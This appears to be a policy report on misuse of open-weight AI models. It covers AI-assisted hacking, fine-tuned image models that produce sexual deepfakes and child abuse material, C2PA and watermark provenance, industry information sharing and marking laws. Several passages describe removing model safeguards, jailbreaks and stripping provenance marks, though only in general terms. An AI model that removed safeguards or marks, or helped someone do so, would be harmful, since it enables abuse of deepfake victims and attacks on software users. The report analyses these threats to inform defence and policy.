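There are a few well-described cases of criminals and spies using AI agents to carry out attacks. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites two published by Anthropic. The attackers had used Claude, a closed model, and the public probably knows about these cases partly because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing. The developer of an open-weight model can't publish a similar report about people who run it privately. Published cases will therefore make closed models look like a larger share of the problem than they are.

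### Incidents in October and November 2026

Soon after Lambert's post, researchers disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the development platform GitLab. People began to call the month "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He added that "fine" might have been the wrong word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make. He still thought finding an exploit was only one step toward harm, since someone also has to get it to the victim.

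The failures continued in November. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a few weeks of incidents, including the loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a breach of a US Air Force cloud service and break-ins at several software companies. It does not attribute any of these events to an AI model, and some entries were not attacks. US flights, for example, stopped because of a router upgrade. Lambert also notes that cryptocurrency companies have suffered large thefts for years, so even the Binance loss is weak evidence about new AI models.

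Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, attributes outages to more AI-assisted attackers, software neglected for years, and companies rushing out fixes that break other things. This seems more plausible than a single cause. It also means AI can contribute to an outage without an attack, if it finds flaws faster than people can safely fix them.

Counts of software flaws are also an imperfect measure of harm. Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November security update addressed 1,252 flaws. A flaw that Microsoft fixes may never have harmed anyone, and defenders as well as criminals use AI to look for flaws. The count is good evidence that people are finding more flaws, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws criminals had exploited.

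### How much harm the models add

The dispute is partly about what to compare GLM-5.3 with. A capable model adds harm only if people do damage with it that they would not otherwise have done. Some people who misuse it could have used another open-weight model, bypassed a closed model's safeguards or relied on their own skill. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without advanced models. The security company Aisle claims that its AI system beats Mythos in several tests.

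This argument is stronger for experts than for everyone else, because an expert who could have found a flaw anyway may save only some time. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes researchers' concern that even GLM-5.2 made advanced hacking much cheaper and easier to get. The Firefox experiment gives this concern some support, because Ament and colleagues designed it to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. Such attacks used to require either a lot of time and expertise or special access to a leading closed model. But Ament and colleagues needed considerable effort to set up their work, and they make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

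Saxe makes a different case for added harm. Criminal hacking involves many people with different jobs, and no single task limits it, so a tool that only found flaws might not change much. An AI agent that helps with most of the work could change more, especially when users run it privately and no provider can watch them or close their accounts. This is a reasonable prediction, but there is little public evidence yet of how much criminals have used agents this way.

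Defenders also gain from the same abilities. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the flaws that Z.ai says it found with GLM-5.3 were spread over 269 projects, and some were about 40 years old. Finding a flaw helps only if somebody fixes it, so the Firefox experiment is a clearer example. The attacks on the most recent versions depended on a flaw that was not publicly known, and the researchers told Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in the next release. Defenders who rely on an open-weight model also don't risk a provider withdrawing it.

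Defenders have to repair a flaw and get the fix to millions of users, and attackers can exploit anyone who installs it late. The advantage therefore depends heavily on how fast companies deliver updates. A column in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is an unwinnable battle and that governments should concentrate on improving security. Better security is worth paying for whichever side is right about GLM-5.3, but it takes time, and even a gap of a few months between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a chance to make repairs first.

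On the evidence so far, GLM-5.3 has probably made some attacks cheaper and opened them to more people, but nobody can say by how much. The predictions of immediate disaster look wrong. The next open-weight model could still be harmful, because it may be more capable and the unrepaired software will still be in use.

### Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults

Altered image models have caused the clearest harm. People fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person or to produce sexual material that its developer tried to prevent, and share the altered version. Investigators can often tell such a model's purpose from its name and description, without tracing a later crime back to it.

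Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Hugging Face and another large model-sharing site for model versions made to imitate real people. They found almost 35,000, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% depicted women. The targets ranged from celebrities to people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many descriptions indicated that the model was for making intimate images.

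These figures count models and downloads, not images or victims. The average is about 430 downloads per model, but one person may download many models, or download one and never use it. Not every model of a real person is for sexual images. But a single download can produce any number of pictures, and the study could not count models shared privately. The figures are therefore good evidence that the supply is large and easy to find, but a poor basis for estimating how many people it has harmed.

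The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under British law. These are confirmed cases, because its analysts view each video and judge whether it is illegal.

The foundation can count only what it finds, which depends on where its analysts look and what people report, so the true total is probably much higher. Better searching may explain some of the rise from 13 to 3,440 in one year, but such a steep rise is unlikely to be due to that alone. Video models also improved a great deal over the same period.

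The count does not record how many of the videos came from models with their safeguards removed. Some makers may have used a model that never had effective safeguards, or bypassed a closed service's safeguards. The foundation's earlier research found that offenders use openly available image models because they can run them offline and fine-tune them on pictures of known victims. Given this and the large supply of altered models, tampering very likely contributes to the abuse, though nobody knows how much.

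Whether AI adds harm is easier to judge for fake sexual pictures than for hacking. People made such pictures long before AI, but each convincing one took skill and time. A shared model lets someone without that skill produce them in large numbers. It also matters little to a child or adult whose face appears in such a picture that the offender could in principle have made it by hand.

### The effects of missing provenance marks

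There is much less evidence that removing provenance marks has caused harm. To demonstrate such harm, an investigator would have to show that an AI image or recording once had a mark, that somebody removed it, and that the content then deceived people who would have recognised it as AI-made if the mark had survived. The studies of social networks do not establish all of this. Some of the unlabelled deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found may never have had a mark, and people do not necessarily believe what they view.

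Better evidence is also hard to collect, because an investigator would need the marked original or the AI company's record of making the file. Even then, the mark might not have helped, since many platforms don't read marks that are still in the file and many viewers would not look for a label.

Researchers have repeatedly shown that provenance marks disappear, both by accident and through deliberate attacks, but not how often this changes what people believe or do.

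## Why protection depends on cooperation, and the schemes that exist

A company that marks its pictures, or trains a model to resist tampering, depends on other companies for most of the benefit. A mark is useful only if the companies that later handle the picture keep the mark and show it to viewers. A tamper-resistant model gives little protection if attackers can download an equally capable one that is easy to alter.

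### Provenance as a chain

An AI-made picture usually passes through several companies' software before anyone sees it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI tools mark 90% of the pictures they make, editing programs preserve 80% of the marks, social networks keep 50% of those, and viewers see a label on 50% of the pictures that still have a mark. Out of 100 pictures, 90 start with a mark, 72 have one after editing and 36 after uploading, and viewers see a label on 18:

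0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.18

| Change | AI tools mark | Editors preserve | Platforms keep | Viewers see a label | Share that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| AI tools mark everything | 100% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Platforms keep more | 90% | 80% | 90% | 50% | 32% |
| Platforms keep more and label more | 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 58% |

Improving one stage multiplies the result by the new rate divided by the old one. AI companies in this example already mark 90% of their pictures, so marking all of them would raise the result by a ninth. If platforms went from 50% to 90%, the result would rise by four-fifths.

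In practice, the stages are less separate than in the example. When a user uploads a picture, LinkedIn reads its record, adds a label and then removes the record, so LinkedIn's own viewers lose little. A watermark gives the information a second way to reach viewers. If it survived editing 95% of the time and uploading 95% of the time, viewers in the example would see a label on 41% of pictures instead of 18%. But a watermark can't make up for a tool that adds no marks or a platform that shows no labels.

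The later stages do seem to be the weak ones. *Digital Provenance*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites a June 2026 test in which only three of nine major platforms accepted C2PA-signed files automatically. On the others, the files ran into transfer limits, moderation procedures or old publishing systems that strip metadata. In 2025 Digimarc released a browser extension that displays C2PA records on web pages. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reports that the extension proved mostly useless in two weeks of testing, and attributes this to C2PA's disjointed rollout rather than to the extension. Leica and Nikon had started adding C2PA to their cameras three years earlier.

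### Whether provenance promises too much

Rubinlake cites *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, as a warning about what these systems can deliver. The chain is one good reason for such a warning, because a company can truthfully advertise that it marks every picture it makes while very few viewers benefit.

C2PA's supporters mostly accept that the later stages matter. OpenAI writes that "provenance only works if it survives beyond the first platform", and says it had its products certified to give platforms a trusted way to read its records and pass them on. Certification makes this possible, but platforms still have to preserve the records.

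Some supporters expect C2PA to reach a tipping point. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, compares it to HTTPS, the encryption that protects web connections. He says people would immediately distrust a bank's website without HTTPS, and a picture without a C2PA record could become just as suspicious. flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes* objects that HTTPS has a central system for deciding whom to trust and a simple test with two outcomes.

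C2PA now has a central trust list too, so that difference is smaller than it sounds. A bigger difference is that a browser connects directly to the bank, while images often pass through social networks that can resize them and remove their provenance data. A few browser makers could also warn nearly all web users about sites without HTTPS, but no similar group controls how people view images.

Supporters also point to C2PA's growth, but the number of members is a poor measure of how many records reach viewers. C2PA announced in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of its standard. Yet hardly any of the news images that the IPTC sampled in July had a C2PA record.

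Provenance can work well when a picture passes through only a few steps before someone relies on it. Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, accepts that authentication is "not a silver bullet" but argues that signing a picture as the camera takes it gives a firmer basis for decisions about matters such as insurance claims. Ibrahim works for Truepic, which sells this technology, but the argument is sound. An insurer could require customers to photograph a damaged car with an app that signs the picture and sends it straight to the insurer. If each step worked 95% of the time, about 90% of pictures would arrive with a valid record. The insurer could also ask for another picture whenever the record was missing, which a person scrolling through a social network can't do.

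### The weakest developer

Safeguards against misuse differ from provenance chains, where each improvement delivers at least a few more labels. Suppose ten open-weight models are about equally capable, and nine of them resist tampering. An attacker who knows this will download the tenth, so going from five resistant models to nine would do almost nothing against that attacker.

Moonshot's filter removed hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but an attacker who switched to the rival DeepSeek model would have recovered about half of it, judging by Moonshot's own test scores.

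The argument applies only if the models are comparable. If the tenth model is six months behind the others, the nine resistant models delay an attacker by about six months, which may be long enough to repair a lot of software. People with little skill or determination may also try one well-known model and give up. Since nobody can recall a released model, an agreement among all ten developers would protect only against capabilities they had not yet released.

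### Who pays and who benefits

An AI company that marks its output pays for the marking system and deals with the complaints, while most of the benefit goes to other people who see the pictures elsewhere. The company's own customers already know they used AI, and some would prefer that nobody else knew.

Platforms have a similar problem. Suppose one of the ten equally large social networks in the earlier example raises the share of marks it keeps from 50% to 90%, while the other nine stay at 50%. The average rises to 54%, and the share of all AI pictures that reach viewers with a label rises from 18% to 19.4%. On the improved network, that share is 32%, so its users gain something, but people who dislike the labels can post somewhere else.

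Developers of open-weight models have even less reason to act alone. One defence, TAR, cut a Llama model's score on a general test by more than half. Customers comparing models can see the lower score but not the attacks that the defence prevented. Data filtering reduces performance less, and a developer that published a good filter would save others much of the work. But it would also help its competitors, which may be one reason companies disclose so little about their filters.

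Law can change these incentives. AI Frontiers' *AI content must now carry a label* explains that many companies will probably use C2PA to comply with the EU and Californian rules on marking AI content, although neither set of rules names it. A shared standard also reduces the work for each company that adopts it later, because a platform can read many companies' records with one program.

### What C2PA's conformance programme checks

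C2PA's members share a technical standard and a list of signers that programs should trust when they check provenance records. Signers could join an interim version of the list by doing little more than emailing in a certificate, according to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026). C2PA froze that version on 1 January 2026 and replaced it with a list tied to a conformance programme, which certifies both the products that create or check these records and the authorities that issue certificates.

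*Raising the bar for trust*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, compares the programme to those that certify Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices. The programme has two security levels, and Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher one. Applicants sign a legal agreement, supply diagrams and other documents, and answer questions from the programme's staff.

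In the first phase, however, applicants vouch for their own compliance, because audits are complicated and C2PA wanted to start quickly, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). Golaszewski and colleagues found that products are certified without anyone examining their source code or how they work, and that the programme sets no security requirements for programs that check provenance data. They recommend independent audits.

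The comparison with Wi-Fi therefore understates the problem. The owner of a faulty Wi-Fi device soon notices that it won't connect, but a faulty checker can report a forged record as valid, and its user has no reason to doubt the result.

The main penalty for a signer that can no longer be trusted is losing its certificate. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026) reports that Nikon suspended its signing service when it revoked certificates over the flaw in its Z6 III camera. Nikon acted responsibly, but revocation has little effect while C2PA lets checkers ignore it, and a signer that cheated on purpose could benefit from the same gap.

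The programme also does little about social networks, the weakest part of the chain. A network that only stores and displays pictures neither creates nor checks records, so it can discard them all without failing any certification. In July 2026 TikTok moved up to C2PA's steering committee, a move C2PA expects to help it develop the standard. In Indicator's audit a few months earlier, TikTok had labelled only about a third of the AI content. Its new position may raise that rate but does not guarantee an improvement.

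### Sharing one watermark

A detector built for one company's watermark usually can't read another's. OpenAI's public checker, introduced in May 2026, recognised only OpenAI's content at launch, so someone with a suspicious picture had to guess which company's checker to use.

Google has partly fixed this by letting other companies use SynthID. In October it opened a website where anyone who signs in can check a picture, video or recording. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Korea's Kakao. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that Apple will follow soon.

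Google had put SynthID, the shared mark, on more than 100 billion images and videos by May, and people were checking for it about a million times a day in October. At that rate, a year of checks would equal less than 0.4% of the marked images and videos. Most people will therefore learn that a picture came from AI only if a platform tests uploads automatically and adds a label.

Google's public site has daily limits and bans bulk checks by software, so a platform would need a separate arrangement with the company. OpenAI has let other organisations build its checker into their own software since July. Wider access makes labels easier to add, but it also gives attackers more chances to test whether they have removed a mark.

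A company that stopped using SynthID would suffer no obvious penalty. The site would find no mark in the company's new pictures and would return the same result as for an ordinary photograph. Google tells users that this result doesn't rule out AI, but the company could still benefit if people confused its pictures with photographs.

Companies can also share tools for tracing models. Rubinlake describes a free program from Cisco that compares an unknown model with stored fingerprints of about 150 well-known ones. A hosting site could use it to find unlabelled copies of popular models without building its own collection of fingerprints. The program gives a similarity score, so a person would still have to review close matches.

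### What AI developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit through which leading AI developers share information about misuse. Its *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers threats, dangerous capabilities, and flaws in models, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

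The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety procedures, and that this has made their systems safer. The claim is plausible but hard to check because the exchange is confidential. If one company discovers a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' closed models, the rivals can block it on their own servers within days. Companies can't do this for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so the scheme is less useful for those models.

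The Forum's membership is a bigger limitation. Its director, Meserole (2026), listed six members in testimony to the US Congress in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six are American. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which make some of the most capable open-weight models, are not on the list. An attacker can still use Z.ai's GLM-5.3, however well the six members cooperate.

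Adding members would help, but every new member increases the risk of a leak, and a collection of working jailbreaks would be very useful to criminals. One compromise would be to share the attacks with a small group and the resulting defences with everyone.

In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and warns that a scheme combining them could be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. This seems right, because a warning to a competitor about a new jailbreak has to be fast and can be incomplete, while a report to a government after a serious attack has to be thorough. The distinction also means that sharing information privately between companies does not replace reporting to a regulator.

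Companies have a stronger shared interest in stopping child abuse. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched a programme called Lantern in 2023. When a company closes an account for grooming a child, it can give other members the account's email address or username so they can look for the same person on their own services. A match is only a lead, and each company investigates before it acts. The programme is suited to finding offenders who move between platforms, but someone who makes abusive images with an open-weight model on a private computer has no account to report until they share the images or contact a child.

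### Government testing and Chinese developers

Government institutes can pool their expertise and test models together. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies took part voluntarily, and neither institute had the power to stop a release.

An open-weight model is easier to test in one respect, because an institute can download it without the developer's permission. British, American and Japanese institutes have all tested Z.ai's models this way. But attackers can download open weights too, so a bad result after release comes too late to keep the model from them. Cooperation with the developer is valuable because it allows testing before release.

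Chinese developers have made some international commitments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to set a level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own limits.

Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 went further in practice than many written promises do, but its competitors had no obligation to do the same. Because attackers can choose the least protected model of comparable capability, an agreement that left out either the leading Chinese or the leading American developers would achieve little against determined attackers.

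### Privacy and the risk to journalists

A provenance record can expose the person who made a picture. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker captures evidence of a company's wrongdoing and wants to give it to investigative reporters anonymously. Her distribution partners require software that supports C2PA, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. The footage could carry a record that leads back to her, even though she used no AI.

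WITNESS generally supports AI transparency rules, so its concern is harder to dismiss as opposition to provenance. NCC Group's *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (2026) makes the similar point that a system can endanger vulnerable people by working as its designers intended.

C2PA has tried to limit the danger. According to World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, identity and trust in C2PA*, the standard lets people redact some sensitive details and asks that products make its use optional. But companies that build on the standard may not follow that guidance, and C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms that the system could cause people to lose control of their personal information and help to suppress speech. The filmmaker's case also shows that making the feature optional may do little to protect someone whose business partners insist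 on it.

She could delete the record, but the World Privacy Forum notes that its absence can count against the footage. A safer design would keep the signer's identity separate from information about how software made or changed the file, so a platform could label AI content without learning who created it.

### Small developers, large companies and competition law

Stricter certification makes it harder to produce false records, but also harder for small companies and volunteers to take part. A developer that once had to email a certificate now has to prepare documents and sign a legal agreement. The independent audits that Golaszewski and colleagues recommend would add to the cost. The audits are still worthwhile for products that people use to judge evidence, but C2PA could let large members pay for them or exempt small tools that only label AI images.

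Cooperation can also give a few companies a lot of power. Google controls the watermark that several rivals now use and the public site for detecting it. A Google employee is one of the three chairs of the task force that designed C2PA's conformance programme, and a Google phone was the first to reach the programme's top level. This is a good reason for outsiders to audit the programme, though it doesn't show that anybody favoured Google, since few companies have as much experience with signing or as many engineers to spare.

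Competition law is another obstacle, because it restricts what rival companies can agree on. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal arrangements keep the exchange within antitrust rules. Warning a competitor about a jailbreak doesn't obviously harm customers, but an agreement among competitors not to release models above a certain capability could look much more like an agreement to limit supply, even if their motive was safety. Solving the weakest-developer problem requires that kind of joint commitment, so companies may need a government to approve the arrangement or make the rule itself.

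### Preparing for removal that succeeds

Some people will remove safeguards and marks however well companies cooperate, so it makes sense to reduce the damage they can do afterward. One way to reduce the damage from hacking is early access, in which a developer lets defenders use a powerful model before everyone else can. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and Z.ai did it for two weeks with GLM-5.3.

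Early access helps only if defenders find a flaw, software makers fix it, and users install the fix in time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders find 80% of the flaws that attackers would later have used, software makers fix 75% of those in time, and 70% of users install the fixes before an attack. Early access then blocks 42% of the possible attacks. This would rise to about 53% if defenders found every flaw, and to 57% if instead 95% of users installed the fixes. Speeding up updates may therefore be a better investment than building an even better model for finding flaws.

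Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by months. That lag would be far more useful to defenders than Z.ai's two weeks, but only if they get early access to the closed models and have enough staff to handle what they find. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may receive hundreds of reports and have one free evening a week. Z.ai's offer to scan open-source projects helps find vulnerabilities, but many maintainers will also need money or help writing the fixes.

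Early access shares some problems with other schemes. The developer decides who counts as a defender, which may favour large companies, and every trusted organisation is another place from which access could leak. A developer can reduce the first problem by including maintainers of small but important projects, and can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the model on its own servers during the trial.

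Other defences don't depend on AI companies. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer had help from an AI model. A bank can call a customer back on a known number instead of trusting a familiar voice.

Journalists can check a photograph by talking to the person who took it and comparing it with other pictures of the same event. Princeton CITP's *Holding the Line* (2026) collects ideas from a June workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists on verifying information. Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact* urges toolmakers to work with reporters, because audiences want to know whether an image is genuine, and reporters often can't explain a detection tool's confidence rating.

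These defences work best when there is time to act between the misuse and the harm. They do much less for someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image, because the harm begins when someone makes or shares it. For this abuse, keeping altered models off public sites and removing the images quickly matter more than teaching viewers to recognise fakes.

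## What the law requires of developers, platforms and users

A company that ignores a voluntary scheme usually loses little. Since September 2025, laws in China, India, the EU and California have made some of this voluntary work compulsory. Nearly all of these laws concern marking AI content. Far fewer laws protect the safeguards inside a model, and neither the EU nor California has a general ban on removing a model's refusals.

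| Who has the duty | Where | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | EU | Mark AI text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| AI developers | California | Put a hidden disclosure in AI images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 for large developers, 30 September 2026 for the rest |
| Large platforms | California | Detect and show provenance data, and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
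| Model hosts | California | Not knowingly offer systems that leave output unmarked | 1 January 2027 |
| Large platforms | India | Ask users whether uploads are AI-made, check the answers and add labels | 20 February 2026 |
| Platforms | China | Check uploads for AI marks and add labels | 1 September 2025 |
| Everyone | China | Not maliciously remove marks or supply tools for it | 1 September 2025 |
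| Companies and professional users | EU | Not offer or use AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | 2 December 2026 |

### Developers in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as AI-made. A provider is whoever develops an AI system and offers it under their own name. The marks must be effective, robust and compatible with other systems as far as this is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing, such as brightening a photograph, are exempt.

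The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, gave older products more time to start marking their output. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an image generator already on sale in July had until 2 December, while one launched in September had to mark its output from the first day.

A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Act applies the lower figure to small companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000.

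The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. In June the Commission published a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for meeting the duty (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts wrote the code (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Drafts combined signed metadata with an invisible watermark, which makes sense because ordinary handling often destroys the metadata and leaves the watermark. Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). A company can use another method, but it will probably have to explain why that method works as well.

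Article 50 has already changed what companies do, as OpenAI's text watermarks for EU users show.

The Act also gives duties to deployers, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. They must disclose when a picture, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties don't apply to purely personal use.

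Article 50 does not exempt free and open-source systems, but its marking duty applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system. A developer that publishes only a model's parameters can therefore argue that the duty belongs to whoever builds a product with them. On that reading, a business that builds an app with the model must mark its output, but Article 50 does not forbid someone from running the model at home without the marking code.

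### Developers in California

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) took effect on 2 August 2026 and at first covered only developers whose systems had more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, an amendment in force since 30 September, rewrote much of the act and removed that threshold. The act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California, including a student who publishes an image model.

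The amended text (CalMatters, 2026) requires a hidden disclosure in AI images, video and audio, but not text. The disclosure must give the developer's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Developers must also offer a free tool for checking content, but they can now direct users to a suitable tool that someone else runs, which makes the law much cheaper for small developers to follow.

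SB 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June draft, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), quotes one reason from the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker: visible labels can lead people to assume that everything without one is authentic. That assumption would often be wrong at present.

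The law requires the hidden disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. A C2PA manifest alone is neither, so a developer that relies on one would have to argue that nothing stronger is feasible. That argument is difficult to make when competitors already watermark the same kind of image. Becker himself acknowledged that some marking methods can't yet withstand deliberate attacks.

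The requirement is harder to apply to open-weight models, because users can leave out the marking code or alter the parameters. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a blog post written before the bill passed, describes two possible readings: either the bill's feasibility wording exempts open-weight models altogether, or publishing them in California is illegal. A more sensible reading would require developers to supply marking code that is on by default, or to put a mark in the parameters, even though neither will stop a determined user. A court could reasonably adopt this reading, but none has yet decided the question.

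The chairs of the European group that worked on marking called the European and Californian rules aligned, in a statement quoted in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). This is broadly right for images, but a company that sells only a text model has marking duties in Europe and none in California.

### Customers who remove the marking function

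Many businesses license a model from its developer and build their own product with it. The earlier version of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* required developers to include a term in their contracts with these customers that the marking function be kept. If a developer knew that a customer had removed the function, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

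GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are meant to be permanent, so a developer can't withdraw them. Kühn (2026), in *Another Reason to Give Up GitHub!*, replied that GitHub had misunderstood how these licences work, and that the models in question don't qualify as free and open-source software anyway. He has a point about many models, since their developers often publish the parameters without the training data. But some developers do use standard open-source licences, as Black Forest Labs did when it released a version of FLUX.2 klein under Apache 2.0. The objection is about the licence, so it applies to these models whether or not they qualify as open-source software.

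SB 1000 mostly avoids the problem by letting the developer send a notice instead of ending the licence. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new procedure:

1. When it grants a licence, the developer tells the customer about the customer's duties under the law.
2. If the developer learns that an identifiable customer has altered the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the customer's permission or send a notice.
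3. A customer who receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and distributing it, and to report which it has done.
4. If the customer doesn't report back, or reports doing neither, the developer must inform the state's Attorney General.

The two deadlines total one week. Under the new rules, the statute requires a customer to stop even if the licence has no end date.

The second step is the weak point because the developer has to know about the change and who made it, and SB 1000 explicitly does not require developers to monitor or investigate. A company that sells a model to fifty businesses may well hear that one of them has removed the marks, but it will rarely hear about a stranger who downloaded the model and removed them.

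### Platforms

Social networks often discard provenance metadata. From 1 January 2027, California's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) applies to social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. These services must detect provenance data, show users that it exists and let them inspect it. They must also not knowingly strip it, to the extent technically feasible.

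LinkedIn already meets part of the rule by labeling pictures that arrive with a C2PA record, but it would probably have to stop removing the record afterward. It would have difficulty arguing that keeping the record is infeasible, because a platform can sign a new manifest for each resized copy.

The duty covers only data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, which in practice means C2PA and perhaps the IPTC's metadata fields. A platform could probably ignore a proprietary watermark such as SynthID, even though the watermark is more likely than metadata to survive the upload. So although the law may help honest labelling a lot, it may do very little about people who delete the C2PA manifest before they post.

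The EU has no equivalent rule against stripping marks. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to society but gives them more choice in how they do so, and mentions labelling deepfakes as one option.

India gives platforms a more active role. Under rules in force since 20 February 2026, social networks with at least five million registered users in India must ask people whether an upload is AI-made, check the answer with technical tools, and label the content if it is. Services that create AI content must label it and embed permanent metadata where feasible, and they may not let users remove either. A company that breaks the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for what its users post, which could cost a large social network far more than a fixed fine.

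The same rules cut the deadline for obeying an official removal order from 36 hours to three. Faster removal helps victims of sexual deepfakes, since copies spread quickly. But three hours is very little time to find out whether a disputed political video is genuine, so a cautious company will probably take it down.

China's labelling measures deal most directly with missing marks. They took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both visible labels and metadata. A platform that finds AI metadata in a file must label the file as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the uploader says that AI made the content, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If the uploader makes no such statement either, but the platform detects signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated. A picture may therefore still be labelled after its metadata is deleted, but if the uploader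 doesn't declare that AI made it, this depends on detectors that will miss some AI content and wrongly flag some real photographs.

Chinese users can ask an AI service for content without a visible label. The service must first make them accept responsibility for labelling it and then keep a record for at least six months. Investigators can use this record to trace an unlabelled picture, but it also lets the authorities identify who made it.

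### Model hosts

From 1 January 2027, a site that offers models for download in California may not knowingly provide a system that fails to mark its output as the state requires. When Assembly Bill 853 introduced this rule, the marking duty covered only developers with a million users. SB 1000 removed that threshold but left the rule for hosts unchanged, so the rule applies to far more models than before.

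*SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* predicts that hosts won't assess each model. They may instead filter uploads, block Californian users or require every uploader to confirm that a model complies. The last option seems tolerable, because confirming takes an honest developer a minute and a false confirmation gives the host a simple reason to remove the model.

How the rule works depends largely on what counts as knowing. It could discourage hosts from checking their models, because a host that never checks knows less about them. User reports limit this effect, because a host that has read a detailed complaint can hardly deny knowing about the model. Hugging Face makes such reports public, which would make denial even harder.

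The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For developers, large platforms and makers of recording devices, each day counts as a separate violation, so a failure that continues for a year would cost about $1.8 million. The clause on daily violations doesn't mention hosts, and the law doesn't specify whether each model a host offers counts as a separate violation. If a court counted them that way, a host with 1,000 unmarked image models could owe $5 million.

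The rule also does not require models to refuse harmful requests. A host could comply while offering thousands of image models with no safeguards, provided they all marked their pictures. The rule does not cover text models that help with hacking, because California does not require marks on text.

### People who remove marks or supply the tools

A person who deletes the provenance record from a picture generally breaks neither Article 50 of the EU AI Act nor California's AI Transparency Act, because those laws regulate companies that make, license, host or distribute AI systems and content. China is the clear exception, as its measures forbid any organisation or individual from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding AI labels, or providing others with tools or services to do so.

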